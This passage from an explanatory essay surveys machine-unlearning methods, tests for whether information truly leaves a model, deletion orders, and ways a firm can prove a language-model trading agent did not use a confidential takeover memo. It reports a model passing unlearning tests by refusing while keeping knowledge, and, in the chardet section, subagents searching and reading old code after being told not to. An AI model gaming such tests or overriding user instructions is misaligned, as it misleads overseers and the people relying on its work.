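Yoon and colleagues give an example that is closer to trade secrets. A developer trains a model on another company's mathematical solutions without permission, and the model becomes better at mathematics in general. If the model refuses to answer the questions in that data set, it may pass an unlearning test while keeping the improvement. Under the retraining standard, it must lose whatever ability a model trained without the solutions would lack. The owner of a stolen method would want this result, though developers may dislike it.

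### The main methods

#### Training in separate parts

Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, made exact removal cheaper by limiting how much of a model each document can affect. Their method, SISA, works as follows:

1. Divide the training data into shards, with each document in only one shard.
2. Train a separate model on each shard. Add the data in slices, and save a copy of the model before each new slice.
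3. Combine the models' predictions, for example by majority vote.
4. To remove a document, return to the copy saved just before its slice and retrain that one model from there.

With 20 shards of 50 slices each, SISA handled removal requests 4.63 times as fast as full retraining on a data set of purchases, and 2.45 times as fast on images of house numbers. Accuracy fell by less than 2 percentage points. On ImageNet, a harder image data set, SISA was only 1.36 times as fast and accuracy fell by 19.45 points. Starting from models already trained on other data reduced the drop in accuracy to about 2 points.

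Using more shards reduces the retraining needed for each removal, but the developer then has more models to train and maintain, as *SoK* (2026) points out. The amount of retraining also depends on how the documents are distributed. If the bank spread 15 documents about the Birch deal randomly over 20 shards, it would have to retrain about 11 models on average to remove them. If it kept them all in one shard, it would have to retrain only one.

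A developer can apply the same idea within a single model by using modules that can be switched off. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a related method that directs unwanted knowledge into particular weights during training, so the developer can delete those weights later. Training on unlabelled documents about the same subject also mostly changed those weights, which would help if someone had overlooked an email about Birch.

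Another exact method is to replay the training. In *Unlearning at Scale* (Abdullah X, 2025), the developer records the order of the documents, the random seeds and the settings for every step, and saves copies of the model along the way. To remove a document, the developer returns to the last copy saved before the model first trained on it and repeats the later steps with a blank in the document's place. In a test that removed a random 5% of the examples, all 2.8 billion weights exactly matched those from a separate run that had not learned from these examples.

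Replay saves little work when the documents to be removed are scattered through training. With 15 documents at random points in the training order, the first comes on average a sixteenth of the way through, so the developer has to repeat about 94% of the work. The developer also can't use replay without having kept the training records. Those records are also useful as proof of which documents a developer used, since different data can produce the same final weights.

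#### Raising the loss

Training lowers the loss on a document, so the obvious way to undo it is to raise the loss again. A method called gradient difference adjusts the weights to minimise

−(loss on the documents to forget) + α × (loss on documents to keep)

The second term protects the model's other abilities, and α sets how strongly. The process is quick, and the developer needs only the model, the unwanted documents and a sample of ordinary text.

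The damage can spread well beyond the unwanted documents. Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, found that a method of this kind notably reduced general ability, and that a method that disturbs internal activity did so to a lesser extent. Removal can also be too narrow. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, cite evidence that making one sentence less likely can make its paraphrases more likely. For example, the model might stop writing "Elm will bid for Birch" and start writing "Birch's buyer is Elm".

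#### Disturbing internal representations

Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) changes the model's internal activity. Training pushes the activity in chosen layers in a random direction when the model processes unwanted text, and keeps it close to what it was on other text. RMU needs the same materials as gradient difference.

Removing information from a trained model can leave the model incoherent. In an example from Kim and colleagues, a model treated with the unlearning method RMU answered a question about a writer's father with a string of unrelated words.

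#### Distilling into a fresh model

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) showed why changing a model's outputs may not be enough to remove information from it. They trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English alone, then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only one until their outputs were almost identical. When they trained both models further on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster. They also trained a new model, starting from random weights, to imitate the English-only one in the same way. It learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model did.

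Developers usually don't have a model trained without the unwanted data, so they first suppress the information with one of the quicker methods, then train a fresh model to imitate the resulting model. In the experiments, the fresh models generally behaved much like the models they imitated but relearned the suppressed information far more slowly.

Training a fresh model takes a lot of computation. The researchers' cheaper version, UNDO, damages the suppressed model instead of replacing it:

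new weights = (1 − α) × suppressed weights + α × β × random noise

The developer then repairs the damage by training the new model to imitate the suppressed one. A higher α removes more of the old model but makes the repair longer. In tests with small models, those trained at the strongest setting resisted relearning as well as fully retrained models did, with 60–80% of the computation and labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data. With Gemma-2-2B, a more realistic model, scores on a general knowledge test fell by 4.88% on average, and rival methods had a similar trade-off between forgetting and general ability.

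A completely fresh model is safer than a partly damaged copy. The copy still shares much with the original, so it might pick up a preference for Birch from unrelated outputs, as in the owl experiment by Cloud and colleagues.

### Checking that the information is gone

The simplest check is to ask the unlearned model who is about to buy Birch. It should name Elm about as often as a well-informed model that never saw the memo. If that model would name Elm 30% of the time from public facts, an unlearned model that never names Elm is still behaving differently because of the memo.

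TOFU, a widely used test, avoids this mistake. Models learn facts about invented authors and then unlearn some of those facts. The test compares how strongly the unlearned model favours the correct answers with how strongly a retrained model does. Yoon and colleagues complain that several later studies used TOFU without the retrained model and only counted failures to answer. A model that refuses every question would score very well on that measure.

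The investigator should also reword the questions. In tests by Doshi and Stickland, simple rewording, or showing the model five worked examples first, could raise accuracy on questions about supposedly forgotten material more than tenfold. She should then ask about what the takeover affects, such as the value of Birch's shares or the future of its factories. These questions come closest to testing whether the model uses the information, and a filter that looks for the word "Elm" won't affect the answers.

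#### Training the model again

Further training can reveal information that no question brings out. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, start from a strict definition of removal:

I(weights after unlearning; answer) = 0

Here I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing tells you about another. If the memo had given an offer price of $39.20 instead of $41.35, the weights after unlearning should not be predictably different.

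To test this, they had a model unlearn a set of unrelated facts and then retrained it on four-fifths of them. If it could then answer questions about the remaining fifth, the information must have been in the weights all along, since none of the other facts would help anyone guess it. They measured

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

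For facts that Llama 3 8B had learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% for all three methods tested, including gradient difference and RMU. In one test, the researchers applied RMU so aggressively that the model's accuracy on other subjects fell to 25%, and the unlearned answers could still be recovered.

The results were different for invented birthdays that the model had learned in fine-tuning. RMU still had a high recovery rate, but gradient difference and training on wrong answers had rates below 35%. These rates include lucky guesses, and a model that had never seen the birthdays reached 31% accuracy after the same retraining. So these two methods may have removed nearly everything the test could detect. That is encouraging for version C, though it comes from only one data set.

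The bank could adapt the test by retraining its unlearned model on the Birch project's code name and the advisers' names, then asking for the offer price. It should also give the same training to a model that never saw the memo, to find out how often that model guesses the price. If the unlearned model does no better, that is good evidence, but not proof, that the price was removed. Deeb and Roger warn that their test could miss facts hidden separately in different parts of a model.

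#### What newer methods achieve

Later studies have improved on these results without fully solving the problem. *BLADE* (2026) presents a method that scored 0.97 in one version of TOFU, where seven others scored between 0.22 and 0.83. It still did worse after the researchers briefly trained the model on the forgotten examples again. This test is harsher than Deeb and Roger's because the extra training can teach the model the facts again. With the method in *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026), a model relearned such examples more slowly than with gradient ascent, but the method fell short of a retrained model.

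Two other studies try to explain why the knowledge returns. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) compared 50 attempts at unlearning. Later training could undo only the forgetting that happened after the loss on other text had risen by 0.1%. This suggests that retraining easily repairs crude damage to the model and restores the hidden knowledge in the process. According to *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026), the usual methods mainly change the largest patterns in a model's internal activity, which retraining easily restores. Changing smaller patterns as well led to markedly lower accuracy after Deeb and Roger's test.

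Unlearned information can also return when nobody is trying to recover it. *BLUR* (2025) found that harmless further training partly reversed unlearning, especially when the new text overlapped with the removed material. If the bank fine-tuned its unlearned model on Birch's public reports, it could accidentally bring back the takeover plan. Yoon and colleagues cite research in which unlearned information also returned after quantisation, a routine way to shrink a model by storing its weights less precisely. So the bank has to test the version it will use, and test again after every update.

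### Why deleting a document may leave the fact

Even a perfect removal of the Birch memo might change very little. Triantafillou and colleagues describe a measure of how much one training example affects the answer to another. For the memo, it would be

influence = P(model names Elm, trained on everything) − P(model names Elm, trained on everything except the memo)

Suppose these probabilities are 90% and 87%, which are close because emails and minutes also contain the plan. The memo's influence is then 3 percentage points, so a developer asked to delete only the memo could comply while barely changing the model.

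Triantafillou and colleagues would use "untraining" for removing listed documents and "unlearning" for removing a whole subject, including documents that nobody listed. If a model was trained on a memo and an email about the same takeover, and only the memo was listed, a membership inference test on the memo could show that untraining had succeeded while the model still contained information about the takeover from the email.

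*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) argues against relying on unlearning to satisfy the law. Information can't be deleted from a model the way an entry can be deleted from a database. After documents are removed, the model may still produce what was in them. It may generate a deleted phone number, for example, because it has learned what phone numbers look like. An image model trained without copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse could still draw him if its training data included personal photographs in which he appears. Suppressing outputs leaves the information in the weights. The paper concludes that unlearning can help in limited ways but isn't a general solution.

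Yoon and colleagues accept most of this but don't regard a correct answer after removal as a failure if other, authorised data support it. A retrained model would give that answer too, and so should an unlearned one. Some object that retraining a large model is impractical. Yoon and colleagues reply that a developer that can't retrain should say which substitute it used for comparison, or admit that it is only controlling outputs. Triantafillou and colleagues would define successful removal of a whole subject as matching a model trained without any document about it, but they concede that in practice nobody may be able to list all those documents.

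For insider trading, Yoon and colleagues have the better argument. If the bank removes every confidential document and its model still infers from public news that Elm will buy Birch, the bank is free to trade on that inference. An incomplete list is still a problem, though, because one forgotten email can keep the secret in the model.

### An unlearned copy as the comparison model

When retraining is impossible, an unlearned copy could substitute for the model that was never trained on the memo. Suppose the original model recommends Birch in 62% of runs and the unlearned copy does so in 40%. If the unlearning worked, the confidential documents raised the rate by 22 percentage points.

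If the unlearning removed too little or too much, the comparison can be wrong in either direction. A copy that still has the plan might recommend Birch in 60% of runs, which would make the memo look harmless. A copy trained to avoid anything connected with Birch might recommend it in only 5%, and the investigator would blame the memo for an effect of the unlearning. She therefore has to verify the removal before anyone looks at the recommendations. Otherwise, the bank could pick an unlearned copy whose results clear it.

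For this purpose, the copy has to make the same recommendations as a model that never had the information. In principle, it could do so and still relearn the secret quickly, like the bilingual model that imitated the English-only one. But those researchers had the English-only model to compare against. An investigator without such a model has less direct evidence, so she should also require the copy to pass the retraining test.

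As with attribution methods, she can test the unlearning method on 50 invented deals. She trains one copy of the model with memos about the deals and another without them. Then she uses the method to remove the memos' influence from the first copy and compares the two copies' recommendations for the 50 companies. If they match, and recommendations for unrelated companies haven't changed, she has some reason to trust the method.

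That trust may not carry over to a memo from a different stage of training. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) shows that, for models trained in several stages, a method that uses only the unwanted data and doesn't know the model's training history can't be relied on to match retraining. If the developer pretrained on the Birch memo and the investigator added her imaginary memos at the end, her test may be much easier than the real task. She would need to repeat the experiment on a smaller model, adding the imaginary memos at the same stage as the real one.

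### Orders to delete whole models

A regulator can avoid the question of whether unlearning worked by ordering a company to delete the model. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, has used this remedy since 2019. Lawyers call it algorithmic disgorgement, after the rule that a wrongdoer must give up its profits. Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, then an FTC commissioner, argued that a company that collects data illegally shouldn't profit from the data or from any algorithm it developed with them (quoted by the law firm Mintz, 2024). She based the agency's authority on its power to order relief "reasonably tailored to the violation of the law".

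The FTC's deletion orders are weak precedents because most come from settlements. Gesser, Rubin and Gressel explain that the FTC can often obtain terms in a settlement that a court might not order. They expected the FTC to keep seeking deletion unless a court ruled that it lacked the authority.

The FTC may be losing interest in requiring deletion. Law360's *US FTC could be headed away from data deletion remedies* lists Weight Watchers, Amazon and General Motors among the companies whose earlier privacy settlements included deleting data or algorithms. A newer settlement with the dating companies OkCupid and Match Group Americas does not require them to delete data. On the day the FTC announced that settlement, Commissioner Mark Meador said that all options remained open but that a remedy "needs to actually solve the problem".

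*Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* argues that deletion is often the wrong remedy. It distinguishes orders to delete a model because of how a company built it from newer demands to delete one because of how the company used it. The Birch case could involve both, if the bank had no right to train on the memo and then traded on the result. Deleting the bank's fine-tuned model would be a modest penalty, since the bank could train a replacement without the memo in an afternoon, but deleting a large pretrained model because of one memo would destroy months of lawful work.

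Deletion also works only if it covers every copy, including backups and any model trained on the deleted model's output. A court should have the weights preserved until the case is over, because once the model is deleted, nobody can run it again to find out whether the memo affected the recommendation.

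## Showing that the information was not used

The bank has its own reason to preserve the model, which it may need to clear itself. Where the law presumes that a trader who had the Birch memo used it, the bank has to produce evidence that the memo wasn't used. Most of the useful evidence has to exist before the memo arrives.

### Plans made before the information arrived

People can rebut the suspicion by showing that they were already committed to the trade. Rule 10b5-1(c)(1), given in full in eCFR's *Trading “on the basis of” material nonpublic information in insider trading cases*, sets out the formal version. Before becoming aware of the information, the trader must have signed a binding contract, instructed someone else to trade or adopted a written plan. The arrangement must fix the amount, price and date, include a formula, algorithm or computer program that determines them, or leave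 the decisions to someone who doesn't have the information. In the last case, the trader must keep no influence over the decisions.

The trader must also act in good faith. Directors and officers can't trade for at least 90 days after adopting a plan, and everyone else except the company must wait 30 days. Any change to the amount, price or timing ends the plan and starts a new one.

A trading plan doesn't show that someone traded without using confidential information if they already had the information when they adopted the plan. NASPP, an association for people who run company share plans, describes how Peizer, a former chief executive of Ontrak, set up a plan in May 2021 while worried that the company would lose a large customer. One broker wanted him to wait 14 days before trading, so he found another who didn't insist on a delay. He certified in his plan that he had no MNPI, despite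 what he knew about the customer. He then sold 596,357 shares for more than $19 million.

The bank's trading agent probably isn't itself a plan, even though the rule mentions a "computer program". A program that buys 1,000 Birch shares whenever the price falls below $30 would fit the rule, but the agent is a language model that reads new documents every morning, so what it buys depends on what it reads later, including the memo. The waiting period also makes the defence impractical for a desk that trades every day. But a dated plan that doesn't meet the formal conditions can still help the bank rebut a presumption of use.

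### Proving an independent source

Prosecutors sometimes have to prove that they didn't use information they possess. The Fifth Amendment lets a person refuse to give testimony that could incriminate her, but the US government can force her to testify if it promises not to use the testimony, or anything derived from it, against her. If the government later prosecutes her, it already has her testimony.

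In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Kastigar v. United States* (1972), witnesses objected that prosecutors could exploit compelled testimony in ways nobody could identify, such as finding new leads. The Court responded by relying on the burden of proof. Prosecutors must prove that their evidence came from "a legitimate source wholly independent of the compelled testimony", and merely denying that the testimony tainted their case isn't enough. In *United States v. Hubbell* (2000), the Court confirmed that the protection covers testimony that merely leads to incriminating evidence.

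A careful prosecutor would list her evidence and deposit the list with a court before the testimony is given, so that nothing on the list can derive from it. The list doesn't cover evidence she finds afterwards, or choices such as which witness to question first. Defendants have argued that a prosecutor who has heard the testimony can't help using it in making such choices.

The *Kastigar* rule doesn't apply to the bank, but it is a useful model of strict proof. The bank wins under *Lipson* if it would have made the same trade without the memo, whereas the *Kastigar* test is where the evidence actually came from. Suppose the agent reads the memo, searches for public news about Birch and writes a rationale from what it finds. Every fact in the rationale has a public source, but the memo may be the reason the agent looked up Birch instead of one of 500 other companies. Using the memo that way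 would make it a forbidden lead under *Kastigar*.

### Counterparts for a model

The closest equivalent to the prosecutor's list is a decision that the agent recorded before it opened the memo. If the log contains an order for 1,000 Birch shares at 10:30 and the agent first opened the memo at 10:42, the memo didn't cause the order. The bank also has to be able to prove that nobody changed the log. It can do this by running the log through a hash function each day and sending the resulting short code to an outsider. The code would almost certainly be different if anyone altered the log, and it doesn't reveal what the log contains.

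A recorded decision doesn't always show that the information was not used. The bank might have recorded "buy", "hold" and "sell" for Birch on the same morning and shown the outsider only the first, so the outsider needs codes for the complete log. The agent may also have learned the secret earlier from another file. If the agent could have cancelled the order after 10:42, it may have let the order stand because of the memo, so the order should go through automatically.

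Logged inputs and settings show what the model was given. Michael and colleagues suggest that such records could help a firm demonstrate that restricted information didn't inform a trade, though they may not help much where knowing possession is enough for liability. If the log is complete and the memo isn't in it, the bank has a good argument that the memo never entered the context. If the memo is there, the log only makes it possible to rerun the model, and the rerun can fail if a supplier has changed the model without renaming it.

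For version C, the bank needs a dated copy of the weights from before it trained the model on the memo. For version B, it also needs a copy of the agent's memory and document store. A copy from before the memo was written can't contain the memo, although it may contain an earlier draft or the emails that led to it. The copy will also lack legitimate information that arrived later, which might explain any difference between its recommendations and the current agent's.

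The bank can then give the clean copy the public material from the morning of the trade. If the copy recommends the same purchase, the public material was enough to produce that recommendation. This doesn't prove that the original model relied only on the public material.

The way the bank sets up the rerun can also leak the secret to the clean copy. A live search would now return news of the takeover, so the bank has to supply the original search results. If an employee who knows about the takeover chooses the documents, her choice may favour Birch. Even the question "Should we buy Birch?" singles out one company, so the bank should have the clean copy choose from all 500 companies the agent covers.

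Better still, the bank could have a clean copy make the decision in the first place and trade only on its answer. The bank would then have to prove only that the copy was clean.

### How many runs a null result needs

Suppose the bank's expert runs the model 50 times with the memo and 50 times without. The model recommends Birch in 26 runs with the memo and 24 without, and she reports no significant difference. That is true but not very helpful, because with rates near one half and 50 runs in each condition, the 95% interval for the difference, calculated as before, extends about 20 percentage points either way. The observed difference is 4 points, so the true effect could be anything from −16 to 24 points. The memo could have raised the rate from 40% to 60%, and the expert might well have missed it.

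Halving the uncertainty takes four times as many runs. Reducing it to 5 points takes about 770 runs per condition, and reducing it to 1 point takes about 19,000. An expert who wants to find no effect can stop early. The bank should therefore have to state in advance how large an effect would matter, say 5 points, and then show that the whole confidence interval lies between −5 and 5.

That takes more than 770 runs. Even if the memo has no effect, the two observed rates will usually differ a little by chance, which pushes one end of the interval past 5 points. In that case, a bank needs about 2,600 runs per condition to have a 90% chance of passing.

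The bank needs far fewer runs if the model nearly always recommends the purchase without the memo. If a clean copy recommends it in all 300 runs, the bank can be 95% confident that the true rate is at least 99%. If the model also nearly always recommends the purchase with the memo, the bounds used for the removal test put the chance that the memo was necessary at about 1% at most. If both rates were 50%, the same bounds would rule out nothing. A high rate without the memo is therefore much better evidence for the bank than a small difference between two middling rates. Under *Smith*, though, the memo could still have contributed to a purchase that would have happened anyway.

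### Averages that hide effects

The bank might test the effect of deal memos across 200 companies and find that the model recommends them in 50% of runs both with the memo and without it. These invented figures show what could lie behind that result:

| Public case for buying | Companies | Recommended without the memo | Recommended with the memo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 100 | 20% | 40% |
| Strong | 100 | 80% | 60% |
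| All | 200 | 50% | 50% |

For companies with a weak public case, the takeover plan makes the model more likely to recommend buying. For companies with a strong one, the memo's restricted status may make the model less likely to do so. The average effect is exactly zero, and more runs would only confirm that. But if Birch is in the first group, there is at least a 50% chance that the memo was necessary for the recommendation.

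The bank should therefore test the exact context of the trade as well as the average, and choose any groups before it sees the results. If an investigator compares 20 independent groups in which the memo has no effect, there is a 64% chance that at least one will show a significant difference by luck.

### Clean rooms

Engineers can also prove independence by how they organise the work. In a clean room, one team studies a rival's product and writes a specification of what it does. A second team, which has never seen the original, builds a new product from the specification. A copyright owner has to show both that the new work is substantially similar and that its maker had access to the original. The second team had no access, so any similarities must come from the shared task or from chance.

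A clean room works for copyright because the law protects the way someone expressed an idea but not the idea itself, which the specification is meant to pass on. With a takeover plan, the idea itself is the secret, so a specification containing "Elm will bid for Birch" would reveal it. A clean room for confidential information therefore has to screen the specification as well as the original documents.

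*Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (Cohen, 2025) gives a mathematical version of the clean room for generative models. It compares the real model with an imaginary one trained on the same data minus a protected work and everything that stems from it, such as parodies. A user is "β-blameless" if, using the imaginary model, she would produce something substantially similar to the missing work with probability at most β. Training is "(κ, β)-clean" if every β-blameless user has a probability of at most κ of copying any protected work when using the real model.

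The definition includes the user because she may supply the protected text in the prompt. The comparison is similar to retraining the model without a whole group of documents, as the bank would do for Birch.

An earlier definition, near access-freeness, compared the real model with a safe one, one prompt at a time. Cohen proves that a model can satisfy this definition and still let a user reconstruct the training data word for word, because each answer may reveal a little and the user can ask many questions. The bank faces the same problem with small trades. If the memo makes the agent buy 1% more Birch in each of 300 orders, a test of one order will probably miss the effect.

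### The chardet rewrite

A dispute over the software library chardet showed how hard it is to set up a clean room with a language model. Chardet detects which character encoding a text uses. Mark Pilgrim released it in 2006 under the LGPL, which requires modified versions to keep the same licence. In 2026 its maintainer, Dan Blanchard, rewrote it with Anthropic's Claude and released version 7.0.0 under the more permissive MIT licence. Corbet reports in *The relicensing of chardet* (2026) that Pilgrim objected, arguing that calling the new version a complete rewrite made no difference because the maintainers had "ample exposure" to the old code.

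Blanchard's *chardet rewrite controversy* draws on the session transcripts to describe in detail what Claude saw. Blanchard accepts that the rewrite was not a true clean room. He had worked on the old code for more than 12 years, and he writes that Claude's training data included it. When asked to describe chardet from memory, Claude explained its internal design at length, but got a formula wrong, left out several components and made up names for values that had none. In the terms used for the Birch case, this is good evidence that Claude possessed information about chardet in its weights.

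He started in an empty folder and told Claude not to look at the old code. On the first day, a subagent (a second instance of the model that handles part of a task) tried to search his copy of it, and he blocked the search. Later he directed Claude to a few old files that he had largely written himself. The biggest exposure came when subagents, without being told to, read a 567-line file from the previous version to make the new one compatible. By then, the new detection engine had been in the project's dated history for two days, which is strong evidence that the file didn't shape the engine.

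Blanchard also used JPlag, a plagiarism detector, to compare the old code (version 6.0.0) with the new code (version 7.0.0). The average similarity was 0.04%, and the maximum was 1.30%. For most earlier pairs of successive releases, the average was above 80%.

These figures make literal copying very unlikely, but they don't settle whether the new code derives from the old. Corbet points out that a translation of chardet into another programming language, Lisp, would also score low, yet most people would call it derived. By contrast, Richard Fontana, who co-wrote version 3 of the LGPL, saw no basis for requiring the old licence (quoted in Willison, 2026). As far as he knew, nobody had identified any protected expression that survived in version 7.0.0.

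Fontana's answer is persuasive for copyright, but it would not be enough if chardet had been a trade secret. Blanchard thought that rewriting it alone would have taken him months at best, and with Claude it took five days. If Claude's memory of the old design saved some of that time, trade-secret law could count this as use, however different the code looks. But Claude also writes unfamiliar software quickly, so the speed alone is weak evidence that it drew on that memory. A better test would compare Claude with a similar model that had never trained on chardet, but Blanchard didn't have one. The contribution of Claude's weights can't be determined from logs of what entered its context.

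Others have since tried the same approach on commercial software. Walled Culture's *As predicted, it’s happening* (2026) describes a developer who used Claude Opus 5.5 to write open-source replacements for seven Adobe programs, and predicts lawsuits over projects like this.

### Limiting influence before training

Differential privacy limits any document's influence on the model. It uses the same inequality as certified unlearning, but the developer guarantees it for every document before training starts. *Selective Differential Privacy for Language Modeling* (2021) gives the usual definition, which requires the inequality to hold between models trained on any two data sets that differ by one record. Developers usually meet this condition by capping how much each record can change the weights at any step and adding random noise.

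The strength of the guarantee depends on ε. Suppose an observer starts with even odds that the memo was in the training data. If ε = 2 and we ignore δ, studying the model could raise her odds to at most e^2, or about 7.4 to 1, which is a probability of 88%. As with certified unlearning, a limit this loose hardly constrains how often the model recommends Birch, so the memo may still have influenced a differentially private model.

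A useful threshold for a bank that expects to be sued is ε = 0.69, because below it the memo can't double the probability of any recommendation. This is a worst-case limit, and the real effect may be much smaller.

The protection weakens quickly when several documents contain the same fact. If k documents reveal the takeover, their combined effect is limited to a factor of e^(kε), again ignoring δ. With ε = 0.1, one document can raise a probability by a factor of at most 1.1, but the 15 documents about the Birch deal can raise it by a factor of up to 4.5. With ε = 2, the limit for 15 documents is about 10 trillion, which offers no practical protection. The bank should ask what the guarantee counts as one record. The guarantee needs to cover the whole deal, but it may count one long memo as ten records if the memo was split into ten pieces.

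Cohen's main theorem has the same weakness. It proves that differentially private training is clean, but only if the data set is "golden", meaning that at most one item stems from any protected work. The user's risk of copying is then at most

(e^ε × N + 1) × β + N × δ

where N is the number of protected works behind the data. With 20,000 works, ε = 2 and δ = 0, a user who wants to keep her risk below 1% needs a β of about 1 in 15 million. Cohen thinks a conscientious user could achieve that, but nobody can check whether she has. He considers a golden data set of tens of thousands of items expensive but feasible, which would be enough for fine-tuning. For pretraining, he calls the task hopeless.

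*Provably Confidential Language Modelling* (2022) uses a narrower guarantee, under which an observer can't easily tell whether the developer trained on a secret or on a blank in its place. This fits the bank's problem well, since the bank needs to hide only the Birch memo's contents, not its existence. But someone first has to find every passage that contains the secret.

Differential privacy also makes models less accurate. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) presents a Google language model trained with this method. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) reports that VaultGemma's one-billion-weight version averaged 39.5% for factual accuracy on science topics, compared with 50.4% for Gemma 3, an ordinary Google model of the same size, and 39.1% for GPT-2, a model from 2019. The two Google models differ in other ways too, so the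 noise added in training may not explain the whole gap.

The guarantee covers only training. If someone later pastes the memo into the prompt, even a model trained with a very small ε can recommend Birch because of it.
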